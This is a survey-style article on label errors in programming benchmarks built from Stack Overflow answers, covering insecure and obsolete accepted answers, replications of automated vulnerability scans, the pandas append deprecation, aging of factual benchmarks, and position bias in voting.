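*Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (Amendola, Rulli and colleagues, 2026) examines whether askers favour answers from men. As part of the study, paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk compared two answers to each of 184 questions. The workers had jobs in information technology but were not necessarily experts on the questions they received. They saw only the text, without names, scores or the accepted mark. Ten workers judged each question, choosing the better answer and rating their confidence. The answer with the most confidence-weighted support matched the accepted one 66% of the time.

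A coin toss would match it 50% of the time. With 184 questions, the Wilson interval for the 66% runs from about 59% to 72%. The judges also agreed poorly with one another, scoring 0.30 on a scale like the one above. Amendola and colleagues conclude that choosing the best answer is inherently ambiguous and often involves several valid options.

The figure may be slightly too high because the researchers dropped workers who got a control question wrong. Each worker's batch included one such question, on which Stack Overflow and every language model in the study agreed. This is a sensible way to remove careless workers, but it also removes some people who disagree with the site.

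The other 34% of cases is therefore not an error rate. A judge may have thought both answers were correct and preferred the clearer one. Workers who did not know the subject may also have preferred a wrong answer that read well. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), participants failed to identify the incorrect answer 39% of the time, although those incorrect answers came from ChatGPT.

Reis, Maia and Dantas (2025), in *How Close Is ChatGPT to Developer Judgment?*, had a language model choose among Stack Overflow answers, then had programmers read the cases where it disagreed with the crowd. They sampled 776 Java questions with at least five answers, where the accepted answer also had the highest score. For each question, they gave GPT-4.1 the accepted answer, the lowest-scoring answer and three others in random order, and asked which was most accurate. It chose the accepted answer in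 433 cases, or 56%, where random guessing would give 20%.

That left 343 questions on which the model preferred another answer. The first author and an adviser, with more than 5 and more than 15 years of Java experience, rated the model's preferred answers from 1 to 5. They rated 235 highly, meaning they solved the problem fully or needed only small changes. The other 108 had more serious shortcomings. So for at least 30% of all 776 questions, an answer other than the accepted one was usable.

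The two raters did not rate the accepted answers, so the study doesn't show that any of them were wrong. In one case the accepted answer compared two dates with the Joda-Time library, and the model preferred an answer that used Java's standard library. In 107 of the 343 disagreements, the asker could not have accepted the model's choice because it had not been posted yet. The accepted answer to one question from September 2008 was posted the same day, and the model chose one from January 2017.

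The model was also not an independent judge, because it had evidently seen the threads in training. Some of its agreement with askers may therefore come from memory. In an early trial, Reis and colleagues labelled the answers with their real Stack Overflow ID numbers. For 96 questions, the model replied with a number that was not among the five options but belonged to another answer in the same thread.

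These results suggest that even a correct reference can lead to grading errors. If a question has several good answers and the benchmark stores only one, a judge that follows the reference closely can mark down a good answer for taking a different approach.

### How far a small hand-read sample goes

Comparisons within a sample are the most reliable results of these studies. Chen and colleagues selected secure and insecure answers in the same way, so their finding that askers accepted both about equally often does not depend on the overall rate of insecure code. That finding is good evidence that using only accepted answers does little to remove insecure Java code from a benchmark.

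These rates are hard to apply to a benchmark with a different mix of questions. If 5% of a benchmark's questions called for Java security code, and 45% of those had insecure reference answers, the insecure answers would add about 2.3 percentage points to the benchmark's label error rate. A benchmark without such questions would have no errors of this kind.

A sample can also be too small or too concentrated to give a useful rate. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017), in *How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely*, had two people read 41 relevant threads that programmers had visited while working on four Android tasks. Twenty of these threads contained ready-to-use code. Ten had only insecure code, seven only secure code, and three both. Even if the 20 threads were a random sample, the true share with only insecure code could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. *Secure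 Coding Practices in Java* (2017) reports vulnerable code in some accepted answers, but 53% of the 497 posts that the researchers inspected were about one framework, Spring Security.

Firouzi and Ghafari drew 40% of their sample from recent posts and 30% from those with the highest scores. The sample therefore better reflects what programmers read now, but the 82% does not estimate the rate for all posts on the topic. Their pattern search of the full set gave 92%.

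None of these studies had experts check the correctness of a random sample of accepted answers on all subjects. Most of the readers looked for security weaknesses, and an answer that explains a function wrongly but harmlessly would pass most of their rules. The general error rate of accepted answers could be well above or well below any figure given here.

Reading a whole benchmark is feasible. Verdi and colleagues spent 868 hours on 2,056 snippets, about 25 minutes each. At that pace, checking the 925 reference answers in StackEval would take one person roughly 390 hours, about ten weeks of full-time work. StackEval covers many programming languages, so the work would need several people with different expertise.

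## Automated scans of the Stack Overflow archive, and what happened when they were repeated

Experts can read a few thousand snippets, but Stack Overflow holds millions, so several research groups have used programs to label hundreds of thousands at a time. The programs can mislabel snippets, and those mistakes end up in the published rates.

Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six of these studies on newer copies of the archive. Four gave clearly different results. Jallow and Bugiel attribute this to changes in the site's content, which would mean that any error rate goes out of date along with the data dump it came from. But in some of the repetitions the tool had also changed, and their appendix shows that this explains much of the difference.

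### How a program labels a snippet

*A Study of C/C++ Code Weaknesses on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used Cppcheck, a static analysis program that checks C and C++ code for faults such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Cppcheck labels faults with numbers from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of software weakness. It could recognise 59 of the 89 types that occur in C and C++.

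String matching is simpler. In the Python study among the six, Rahman, Farhana and Imtiaz (2019) searched for calls to functions that programmers often use insecurely. This method ignores context, so a rule that looks for `eval`, which runs any text as code, will also flag an answer that mentions `eval` only to warn against it.

Static analysis has particular trouble with Stack Overflow answers because many contain only the few lines that solve the problem, and these do not compile on their own. When Zhang and colleagues ran Cppcheck, it raised 154,198 alarms, of which 129,395 (84%) were syntax errors, usually because the snippet was incomplete. They removed these alarms but kept the snippets in the total, so a fragment that Cppcheck could not parse counted as code without a weakness.

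Researchers also have to work out which language a snippet is in. Zhang and colleagues used a program called Guesslang and found it right for 91 of 100 snippets. Jallow and Bugiel tested a later version on 385 random snippets from the whole site, and it was right for 55%. The question's tags named the correct language in only 64% of cases.

### The originals beside their repetitions

Four of the studies used SOTorrent, a version of the data dump that records every edit to each snippet. Its makers stopped releasing it in December 2020, so Jallow and Bugiel used the makers' program to build a new version from the June 2022 dump. The table gives the main figures. The DICOS detector looks for signs of a security fix in an answer's edit history, and the ESLint program checks JavaScript code against a list of rules.

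| Study | What the figure counts | Original | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++, Cppcheck | Snippets of five or more lines with a flagged weakness in any version | 11,748 of 724,784 (1.6%) | 30,254 of 938,643 (3.2%) |
| C and C++, Cppcheck | Flagged snippets that nobody had revised | 8,103 of 11,748 (69%) | 24,388 of 30,254 (80.6%) |
| Python, string matching | Accepted answers with a flagged snippet | 9.8% of 7,444 | 2.2% of 10,139 |
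| C, C++ and Android, DICOS | Edited answers that DICOS flagged | 12,458 of 668,520 (1.9%) | 30,359 of 1,046,052 (2.9%) |
| C, C++ and Android, DICOS | Flagged answers that readers confirmed as insecure | 1,265 of 1,388 (91%) | 194 of 1,788 (11%) |
| JavaScript, ESLint | Snippets in accepted answers that break at least one rule | All 336,643 | All but nine |
| Java cryptography, 2016 data | Snippets labelled insecure | 687 of 2,370 (29%) | Nine had changed label by 2023 |
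| Java cryptography, 2018 data | Snippets labelled insecure | 10,097 of 16,343 (62%) | Eight had changed label by 2023 |

### C and C++: most of the rise came from the method

The repeated scan flagged 158% more C and C++ snippets than the original. Jallow and Bugiel could not repeat the method exactly, because the version of Guesslang that Zhang and colleagues used was no longer available and their paper did not state which version of Cppcheck they used. Jallow and Bugiel dropped Guesslang and used Cppcheck to reject anything that was not valid C or C++. They then tried 15 versions of Cppcheck on the answers that Zhang and colleagues had flagged, and version 1.86 came closest to the original results.

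For the main comparison, however, they used the newer version 2.13, reasoning that anyone doing the study later would have used a newer tool. They acknowledge that version 1.86 would have isolated the effect of the site better. Their appendix gives the count for each combination, so readers can split the change into steps.

| Step | Flagged snippets | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Original result, December 2018 data | 11,748 | |
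| Same data, without Guesslang, Cppcheck 1.86 | 16,533 | +41% |
| Same data, Cppcheck 2.13 | 24,699 | +49% |
| June 2022 data, Cppcheck 2.13 | 30,254 | +22% |

Only the last step reflects changes on the site, and it accounts for 5,555 of the 18,506 additional snippets, or 30%. Over the same period the number of snippets with at least five lines grew by 29.5%, so the flagged share fell slightly, from 3.4% to 3.2%. With version 1.86 on both sets of data, the share fell from 2.3% to 2.2%. Jallow and Bugiel's conclusion that the newer data contains "proportionally more vulnerable snippets" holds only if the tool changes along with the data.

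The rate depends even more on which snippets are in the denominator. In the 2018 data, the 16,533 flagged snippets are 2.3% of all snippets with at least five lines, but 9.7% of the 170,974 that Cppcheck 1.86 accepted as valid C or C++.

Some of the apparent changes in weakness types are also artifacts of the comparison. Zhang and colleagues had already listed null-pointer errors (CWE-476), where a program tries to use a memory address that points to nothing, among the types they commonly detected, but Jallow and Bugiel report them as a type that has appeared since December 2018. Another type appears to rise from 482 cases to 10,911. The first number covers only the latest versions of answers, while the second is larger than Jallow and Bugiel's total for latest versions (7,679), so it must count something else.

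The finding about revisions has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues found that 1,218 of the 3,645 flagged snippets that had been revised (33%) ended up with fewer weaknesses. In the repeat scan, only 221 of 5,866 (4%) did. An edit history only grows, so an improvement made before 2018 should still be there in 2022 unless someone deleted the post or undid the fix. Changes on the site cannot plausibly explain a fall from 1,218 to 221. It is therefore doubtful that the share of flagged snippets that were never revised really rose from 69% to 80.6%, although in both counts most flagged snippets still had their original code.

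The alarms in the original study were fairly reliable. At least two readers examined each of 100 alarms and confirmed 85, which puts the precision (the share of alarms that are correct) between about 77% and 91% by the Wilson interval. They did not check snippets without an alarm, so this result does not show how many weaknesses the scan missed. A benchmark copies only the latest version of an answer, and Zhang and colleagues found weaknesses in the latest versions of 7,481 of the 490,778 answers they scanned (1.5%).

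### DICOS: looking for repairs in the edit history

Hong, Woo and Lee (2021), in *Dicos*, started from the idea that users leave traces when they fix an insecure answer. Their detector, DICOS, compares the oldest and latest versions of an answer and looks for three signs:

- The author has removed a line with a security-sensitive function, such as `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits.
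- A condition or branch in the code has changed.
- The comments or the description have gained a pair of security-related words, such as "fix" and "negative" in the same sentence.

DICOS labels the oldest version insecure if at least two signs are present. Hong and colleagues chose these signs by comparing 3,323 fixes for publicly reported vulnerabilities with 889 ordinary code changes. Conditions or branches changed in 75% of the security fixes and 26% of the ordinary changes.

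The main example is a September 2008 answer about trimming spaces from text in C. After users commented that the code could fail if the text was empty, the author added a check. DICOS is designed to flag the 2008 code, but a benchmark built today would copy the repaired version. Throwing out every answer that DICOS flags would therefore remove many that somebody has already fixed.

To measure DICOS's precision, two researchers read 1,388 flagged answers and confirmed 91% as insecure. More than half of the answers they read were the 788 with all three signs, which were the easiest cases and only 6% of everything DICOS flagged. Among 200 randomly chosen answers with two signs, they confirmed 81%. Weighting the two groups by their share of all flagged answers gives a precision of about 82%.

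When Jallow and Bugiel repeated the check on the 2022 data, their readers confirmed only 11% of the flagged answers, down from 82%. They attribute the drop to changes in the code on the site, but that doesn't explain the DICOS result well, because an answer's oldest version never changes. At 82% precision, about 10,200 of the 12,458 answers flagged in the original study had started out insecure. At 11%, only about 3,300 of the 30,359 flagged in the repetition had. Nearly all of the original 10,200 should still have been in the archive in 2022, with the same edits.

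The program and the people who checked its results by hand are more likely causes. Jallow and Bugiel found several bugs in the published DICOS code, and its way of matching old snippets with new ones produced many false alarms. When they ran it on the same 2020 release that Hong and colleagues had used, it flagged 26,550 answers instead of 12,458. On the 2022 data, it flagged only 14% more than that. The checkers may also have had different standards for what counts as insecure. Jallow and Bugiel report hand checks only for the 2022 data, so we can't tell from their figures whether the program was worse or the checkers were stricter.

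### Why a flagged rate is not an error rate

Hong and colleagues also compared accepted and non-accepted answers. Counting only answers that someone had edited, DICOS flagged 1.67% of accepted answers and 1.99% of non-accepted ones. In the repetition, the figures were 7.72% and 6.61%, which would suggest that accepted answers had become much worse than before and were now slightly worse than non-accepted ones.

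It is unclear what the new figures, 7.72% and 6.61%, are percentages of. They cannot be shares of the edited answers, because DICOS flagged 2.9% of those overall, and any weighted average of the two figures would be at least 6.61%. The appendix gives 92.83% and 93.7% in their place, which look like the shares of answers that DICOS did not flag.

Even if the 7.72% were a correct share, at 11% precision only about 0.8 percentage points of it would be insecure answers, and the other 6.9 would be false alarms. The gap between accepted and non-accepted answers is only 1.1 points, so a small difference in false alarms could produce it. For instance, accepted answers may attract more comments and edits, which DICOS reacts to.

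A detector also misses insecure answers. Let *f* be the share of answers it flags, *c* its precision, and *m* the share of unflagged answers that are insecure. Then

share of insecure answers = *fc* + (1 − *f*)*m*

In the 2022 data, *f* was 2.9% and *c* was 11%, so the flagged answers contribute only about 0.3 percentage points to the total share of insecure answers. The best evidence for *m* is a group of 200 highly voted answers with none of the three signs, of which Jallow and Bugiel's readers judged 12 (6%) insecure. If that rate held for all unflagged answers, they would add 5.8 points, bringing the total to about 6%, and DICOS would have missed almost all of the insecure answers. Highly voted answers may not be typical, so this total is only a rough illustration.

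Jallow and Bugiel report that DICOS had a recall of 87%, the share of insecure answers in their hand-checked set that it flagged. That does not contradict the calculation, because insecure answers that DICOS missed count for far less in that set than they would in the archive. The set contained 1,788 flagged answers and 600 unflagged ones, whereas in the archive unflagged answers outnumber flagged ones by more than 30 to one.

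### Python and JavaScript

The Python rate fell instead of rising. Rahman and colleagues found a flagged snippet in 9.8% of the accepted answers to questions that Python projects on GitHub linked to, but the rate was 2.2% in the repetition. Here the tool did not cause the change, because Jallow and Bugiel used the original code and got the original numbers when they ran it on the 2018 data.

However, the input to the two scans was different. The number of answers rose from 44,966 to 72,202, but the number of snippets fell from 529,054 to 239,575, or from about twelve per answer to about three. Answerers are unlikely to have deleted that much code, so the two releases of SOTorrent may divide or count snippets differently. The number of snippets flagged for code injection more than doubled, from 2,319 to 5,734, while the share of accepted answers with any flagged snippet fell by more than three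 quarters. These results are too inconsistent to show that Python answers became safer.

The JavaScript study reported the highest rate, but its results have the least to do with correctness. Campos and colleagues (2019) ran ESLint on 336,643 snippets from accepted answers and reported that every one broke at least one rule. Violations of style rules made up 82.9% of the 5.6 million total, and the most common was a missing semicolon, which JavaScript usually allows. When Jallow and Bugiel ran the original code on the original snippets, they found that 153,159 (45.5%) had broken no rule. ESLint had been unable to parse them, and Campos and colleagues had counted each parsing failure as a violation.

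Jallow and Bugiel kept that convention for the repetition, so only nine snippets had no violations. ESLint's "possible errors" category, the closest to real bugs, made up about 0.1% of violations in both runs. Total violations rose by 32%, but without a matching count of snippets, this doesn't show whether JavaScript answers got worse.

### Java cryptography: stable labels, unknown totals

The two studies that held up both examined Java code for encryption and secure connections. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to tell secure snippets from insecure ones. According to Firouzi and Ghafari, they trained it on 1,360 labelled snippets, and it marked 30.28% of 3,834 others as insecure. Fischer and several of the same colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger set in 2019.

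Jallow and Bugiel could not rerun either classifier, because the original researchers had published only their labelled snippets and parts of the software no longer worked. Instead, they tracked the labelled snippets through later edits. Two researchers independently judged whether each edit affected security, and they agreed almost perfectly. Of the 2016 snippets that could be traced, 687 had been insecure, and nine of those had been fixed by September 2023. In the 2018 set, eight of 16,343 snippets changed label over five years.

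This is good evidence that people rarely repair insecure cryptography code on Stack Overflow, but not that the overall rate of insecure code stayed the same. Jallow and Bugiel counted 24,767 new answers with relevant tags since the 2016 study, an increase of 88%, and could not classify any of them.

The share of answer snippets labelled insecure also differed between the two sets, at 29% in the first and 66% in the second. Edits were far too rare to cause this gap, which probably comes from differences in how the researchers selected and labelled snippets. Chen and colleagues found a share of 45% by hand.

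### What a benchmark builder can infer from a scan

The age of a dump seems to matter less for insecure code than it appears to in the headline comparisons. The share of C and C++ snippets flagged by the same tool barely changed in three and a half years, and hardly anyone repaired the Java snippets. A newer dump will probably contain roughly the same proportion of these weaknesses. Obsolescence is different, because an answer can become wrong without anyone editing it.

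A rate measured on one dataset does not carry over to another. A published figure depends on the scanner version, the filter and the denominator, and Jallow and Bugiel had to guess at some of these even for a study they were trying to replicate. Their repetitions are easier to check, since reviewers for the USENIX Security conference reproduced the main results from the published code and data. A rate for C++ snippets of at least five lines is also a poor guide to a benchmark full of one-line answers. Zhang and colleagues did not scan snippets shorter than five lines, which made up more than half of the C and C++ snippets they collected.

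A builder can still use a scanner to reduce hand-checking. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 reference answers and a scanner flags 30. The builder reads all 30 and finds four insecure, then reads a random 200 of the other 970 and finds six. Six in 200 is 3%, or about 29 of the 970, so the benchmark has roughly 33 insecure references. Reading only the flagged answers would have found four of them. The Wilson interval for the sample runs from 1.4% to 6.4%, which puts the total between about 17 and 66. This takes 230 readings instead of 1,000, and the estimate doesn't depend on how precise the scanner was on other data.

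## Records of how answers go out of date

Comments on Stack Overflow are a partial record of which answers have gone out of date, because readers sometimes leave one when they try an old answer and it fails. Zhang and colleagues used those comments in their 2019 study of obsolete answers, which found that no asker switched to a different answer.

### What readers' comments record

Zhang and colleagues searched Stack Overflow's August 2017 data dump for comments containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". Software makers call a function deprecated when they advise against using it and usually plan to remove it. The researchers dropped an answer if the same word also appeared in the question or in any of its answers, since the whole thread might then be about old software. This left 52,177 answers.

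To test the method, they checked a random sample of 669 of these against the documentation and confirmed that 502 (75%) were obsolete. Most of the false alarms came from comments that used the words in another sense, or from people who wondered whether an answer might be out of date. They then kept sampling until they had 669 confirmed cases, and read the edits, comments and competing answers for each one.

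Users had updated the obsolete answer in 20.5% of the confirmed cases and posted a new, current answer in 6.3%. These reactions took 118 days on average. In 44.8% of cases a commenter had supplied the correction, but a benchmark that copies only the question and the accepted answer omits it.

Of the 52,177 answers, 44.1% were accepted. People edited 30.7% of the accepted answers after the comment appeared, compared with 24.8% of the others. Some of those edits had nothing to do with the complaint, so at least 69% of the accepted answers still had the text the commenter had objected to.

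Of the comments pointing out that an answer was obsolete, 58.4% arrived within 24 hours of the answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the obsolete answers were probably already obsolete when posted. In one case, a commenter pointed out an old function within two minutes, and the author corrected the answer.

That percentage covers all 52,177 answers, including the false alarms. The share of truly obsolete answers that drew their comment within the first day could be anywhere from about 45%, if every false alarm came that early, to about 78%, if none did. The timing also depends on when people are reading. The asker and rival answerers read a new answer, but there may be no one left to complain about an answer that stops working six years later. The figure therefore doesn't establish that most obsolete answers were already out of date when posted, though it does show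 that a recent posting date is a weak guarantee that an answer is current, because some authors write from old knowledge.

### Why comments cannot give a rate

The 52,177 answers are about 0.2% of the 23 million then on the site. The highest rate for any tag was 0.36%, for Node.js. Neither percentage measures the share of answers that are obsolete.

An answer enters the sample only if a reader notices the problem, bothers to comment, and happens to use one of four words. "This crashes on Python 3" would not count. The filter also removes threads in which another answer explains that the method is deprecated, and these are some of the best-documented cases. So

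share found by comments = true share × chance that an obsolete answer draws such a comment

Zhang and colleagues' data don't show what fraction of obsolete answers draw a comment that would identify them. With false alarms removed, the share of answers found to be obsolete is about 0.17%. The true share would be 1.7% if one obsolete answer in ten draws such a comment, and 17% if one in a hundred does.

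Checking answers directly reveals far more signs of ageing than the comments do. Zhang and colleagues found 21,591 answers that mention an RFC, a numbered document that defines how an internet protocol works. In 10,793 of them, just under half, a newer RFC had replaced the one mentioned, and people had updated only 611. They also tested all 5.5 million links in answers and found 11.9% dead in September 2018. Neither figure is an error rate, because a new RFC often repeats most of the old one's rules, and an answer can survive the loss of a link if it explains the solution itself.

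### Legacy answers and invalid ones

Zhang and colleagues classed 63.8% of the confirmed obsolete answers as legacy answers, which still worked with older software, and the rest as invalid. Because so many still worked for some users, they advise against simply deleting obsolete answers.

An outdated answer can still serve as a reference if the question names the old version. Many questions name no version, since someone asking in 2013 had no reason to say which version of a library was current. Only 27.4% of the comments in the confirmed sample included a version number, so whoever builds the evaluation often has to work out from the documentation when an answer stopped applying.

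Libraries caused 31.7% of cases of obsolescence and programming languages 30.9%. Dead or outdated references accounted for 15.5% and tools for 12.9%. Libraries change on a published schedule, so the exact day an answer became obsolete can often be identified.

### One answer in four versions of pandas

pandas is a Python library for working with tables of data, which it calls DataFrames. For years the obvious way to add rows to a table was a function named `append`. In a Stack Overflow thread titled *appending to an empty dataframe in pandas*, an answer with a score of 536 recommends it. Suppose that a benchmark stores an accepted answer of this kind as its reference, and that a model gives the current method instead:

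```python
df = df.append(data)          # reference answer
df = pd.concat([df, data])    # model's answer
```

The pandas documentation marks `append` as deprecated since version 1.4.0 and gives `concat` as the replacement. pandas' *What's new in 2.0.0 (April 3, 2023)* (2023) lists `append` among the functions removed. This follows the policy in pandas' *What's new in 1.0.0 (January 29, 2020)* (2020), under which minor releases introduce deprecations and major releases enforce them.

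| pandas version | Release date | `append` | `concat` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 and earlier | Before 2022 | Works | Works |
| 1.4.0 | 22 January 2022 | Works, but deprecated | Works |
| 2.0.0 | 3 April 2023 | Fails with an error | Works |
| 3.0.0 | 21 January 2026 | Fails with an error | Works |

A reader reported the removal in a comment on the thread sixteen days after version 2.0.0 came out. The answer was right when its author wrote it and is still right for pandas 1.5, but anyone who installs pandas today and follows it gets an error.

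A formula that counts shared words gives the model's answer a low score because the function name differs. An LLM judge that treats the reference as the standard may also lower the score because the model used another method, though a judge that recognizes that method as valid may not. On pandas 2.0 or later, the model's line would pass and the reference would fail, so an execution-based benchmark has to run on a fixed version of pandas.

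`append` and `concat` are not always interchangeable. If `data` is a single row stored as a pandas Series, `append` adds it as a row. According to an answer in the thread *how to convert dataframe append to pandas concat*, `concat` instead fills the table with missing values unless the user first turns the row into a small table. A model that only swaps one name for the other can therefore be wrong on a question where the old reference was correct when it was written. Someone who sees only that the model's answer and the reference disagree cannot tell whether the reference is out of date or the model has made this mistake.

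In the earlier formula, the model that writes `concat` correctly has *b* = 1 and *p* = 0 on this item, so it wrongly loses a mark. A model that writes `append` has *b* = 0 and *p* = 1, so it wrongly gains one. One obsolete reference can therefore shift the gap between two models by two marks. If a share *e* of the references is obsolete, the gap can move by up to 2*e*.

### Five factual benchmarks in July 2025

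The effect of outdated answers on scores is easier to measure for general knowledge, where a web search can supply the current answer. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured it this way for five well-known benchmarks and eight language models. One benchmark, SelfAware, still gave China as the most populous country, so a model that answered India was marked wrong.

They first had a language model pick out the time-sensitive questions, those with a checkable answer that can change. A program then searched the web for the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025, and an LLM judge decided whether two answers stated the same fact. From these comparisons they calculated two measures, both as shares of the time-sensitive questions:

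- The drift score is the share for which the benchmark's answer differs from the current one.
- The misleading rate is the share for which a model gives the current answer and fails to match the benchmark's.

The table gives their results. The misleading rate is for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The last column is the drift score multiplied by the share of time-sensitive questions.

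| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Misleading rate | Outdated share of whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 19.9% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 17.1% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 24.1% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 23.1% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 22.1% | 3.2% |

The published drift scores thus range from 24% to 64%, but both extremes look doubtful. BoolQ's questions are yes-or-no, so wherever the stored and current answers differ, a model that replies yes or no must match exactly one of them. By the accuracy figures in the same study, GPT-4o-mini matched only the current answer on 17% of the time-sensitive questions and only the stored answer on 13%. These add up to a drift score of 30%, not 64%, and the totals for the other seven models are between 26% and 30%.

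On Natural Questions the discrepancy runs the other way. GPT-4o-mini matched exactly one of the two answers on 35% of the time-sensitive questions, which should be impossible if the answers differ on only 24%. An inconsistent judge could explain some of this. But both drift scores also equal, to two decimal places, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against current facts on the same benchmark, so they may have been copied by mistake. If so, the real figures for all five benchmarks are probably around 30% to 40%.

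The search program made mistakes too. Human checkers accepted 89.5% of 105 search results, and a wrong result can make a sound reference look outdated.

The misleading rate counts only the marks that a model loses unfairly. Jiang and colleagues' third measure, the temporal alignment gap, also subtracts the marks that a model gains by repeating an outdated answer. It is the distortion *e*(*p* − *b*) with the sign reversed, measured on the time-sensitive questions. Scaled to the whole benchmark, it shows that replacing outdated reference answers with current ones would raise GPT-4o-mini's score on TruthfulQA by about 3 points. On BoolQ, the correction would raise its score by 0.6 points and lower that of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, by 1.7, changing the difference between their scores by 2.3 points.

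None of the five benchmarks takes its answers from a voting site, so the percentages can't be applied to Stack Overflow. The same measures can be used there, with the library's documentation or a test run replacing the web search. The share of time-sensitive questions is probably much higher in programming, since most answers depend on the software version. An outdated programming answer can also still be right for people using old software, while the answer that China is the most populous country is now wrong for everyone.

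Old material in the question itself can also lead a model to agree with stored answers, even when they are out of date. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and Jiang and colleagues ran the models with and without it. Without the passage, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the current answers 4.4 points more often than with the stored ones, but with it, 14.9 points less often. This result probably carries over to Stack Overflow. Questions there often contain the asker's own code, written for the software of the time, which could have the same effect.

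### How often models use deprecated functions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, tested this effect on code. They collected 145 pairs of a deprecated function and its replacement from eight Python libraries, including pandas. They found 28,125 functions on GitHub that called either function in a pair, cut each off just before the call, and had seven models write the next line.

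Most completions used neither the deprecated function nor its replacement. When they used one of the two, it was the deprecated function 25% to 38% of the time across models. Models used the deprecated function in 70% to 90% of these cases when the preceding code had originally used it, compared with 9% to 18% when that code had used the replacement. For pandas, the rate of deprecated use ranged from about 30% to 80% across models, though on only 138 prompts.

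These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest was GPT-3.5. More recent work on deprecated functions has also used small models. To collect cases of outdated knowledge, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, found over 900 prompts for each of three small open models on which the model produced the deprecated function in all three attempts. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) assembled between 2,117 and 3,043 instances per model, also for three small models, to use in making them forget old functions. Both sets contain only failures, so neither gives a failure rate.

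Telling a model about a change helps only partly. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a description of each of 270 library changes and asked for code that followed it. The models adopted the change in about 75% of cases, and 43% of that code ran. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66%. When models failed to adopt a change, they used the old function in 16% of cases and left out the new one in 42%. The models were again older or small, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini.

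Evidence on stronger models concerns library versions, not individual functions. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 Stack Overflow questions with accepted answers. Each model had to write code and name the version of every library it used. The versions lagged 9 to 31 months behind the model's training cutoff. Between 20% and 63% of the answers passed a check that installed those versions and looked for mismatches with the code. Most failures happened at installation, and the check ran on Python 3.12, which many old releases do not support. The models still lean towards old software, but the study does not show whether they would call `append`.

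Wang, Wu and colleagues drew questions posted in 2020 or later from a dump updated in January 2026. Of these, 75% dated from 2022 or earlier, before pandas, the most common library in the set, removed `append`. Anyone who builds an evaluation from accepted answers in the same dump without checking them against current library versions will copy many that predate such removals.

The figures in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* allow a rough estimate of how outdated references affect benchmark scores. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's references use a removed function, that the judge follows the reference strictly, and that every model uses either the old function or its replacement. After outdated code, GPT-3.5 chose the old function 85.7% of the time, so if the questions contain such code, the outdated references would raise its score by 5 × (0.857 − 0.143), or about 3.6 points. After up-to-date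 code, it chose the old function 17.8% of the time, so the same references would lower its score by about 3.2 points.

A model that always uses the current function loses the full 5 points either way. The obsolete references would therefore give GPT-3.5 an advantage of about 8.6 points over the up-to-date model on questions that quote old code.

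## Experiments on the people who vote and read

Readers don't reliably vote down faulty answers, such as those that call a removed pandas function or turn off a certificate check, even though thousands of people may have read them. Requiring a minimum score therefore doesn't remove most label errors from a benchmark. Experiments on voters and readers help explain why. Votes depend partly on an answer's place on the page, and trying the code doesn't reveal some faults.

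### Answers near the top get more votes

Answers at the top of a Stack Exchange page could keep gaining votes because they are better or because more people read them, and it is hard to separate the two effects using voting records alone.

Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2017), in *The myopia of crowds*, analysed almost 35 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities. They tested which features of an answer best predicted whether a user would vote for it or the asker would accept it. The strongest predictors were its position on the page and its share of all the words in the thread. The answerer's reputation, the number of links and the readability of the text mattered little. In threads with many answers, a model that used only the order of the answers predicted choices about as well as the full model.

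Users were also more likely to vote for an answer once the asker had accepted it, perhaps because of the acceptance mark or because Stack Overflow listed accepted answers first at the time. This weakens StackEval's filter, because the upvote it requires may result from the acceptance rather than from an independent judgment. Askers relied on an answer's position and length more than voters did, so Burghardt and colleagues suggest that the top-voted answer may be a better standard than the accepted one.

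These are correlations, and a controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. For *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) took real questions and answers from Stack Exchange's site for English learners and paid people to pick the best answer to each of ten questions. Each participant saw either two or eight answers per question, in random order. For 228 of them, the page also showed made-up scores, with the highest score at the top.

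The order had nothing to do with quality, so the top half of the list should have received half of the choices. With the fake scores, it received 58% when there were two answers and 68% when there were eight. Without scores, participants favoured the top of the list less, and with only two answers they slightly preferred the second.

The researchers then compared the results with 790,000 real votes on two-answer threads from Stack Exchange's non-technical sites. Real voters favoured the top answer almost exactly as much as the participants had, even though the real order should partly reflect quality. With eight answers, real voters favoured the top answer more than the participants did, and the difference may reflect answer quality.

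In August 2009, the sites stopped listing answers with equal scores oldest first and began listing them in random order. Burghardt and colleagues found that on Stack Overflow, the older of two tied answers was up to 30% more likely to get a vote when it always came first than when the order was random. The effect grew with the number of answers. With 15 on the page, the older answer's chance was about 45% before the change and 35% after it.

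Many questions don't get several answers. The communities in *The myopia of crowds* averaged fewer than two per question. When a question has only one answer, its position on the page can't mislead anyone, but neither the asker nor the voters have compared it with another.

### The advantage of answering first

An early answer can collect votes before other answers appear. It may also be better, since experienced users tend to answer sooner, according to earlier research that *The myopia of crowds* cites.

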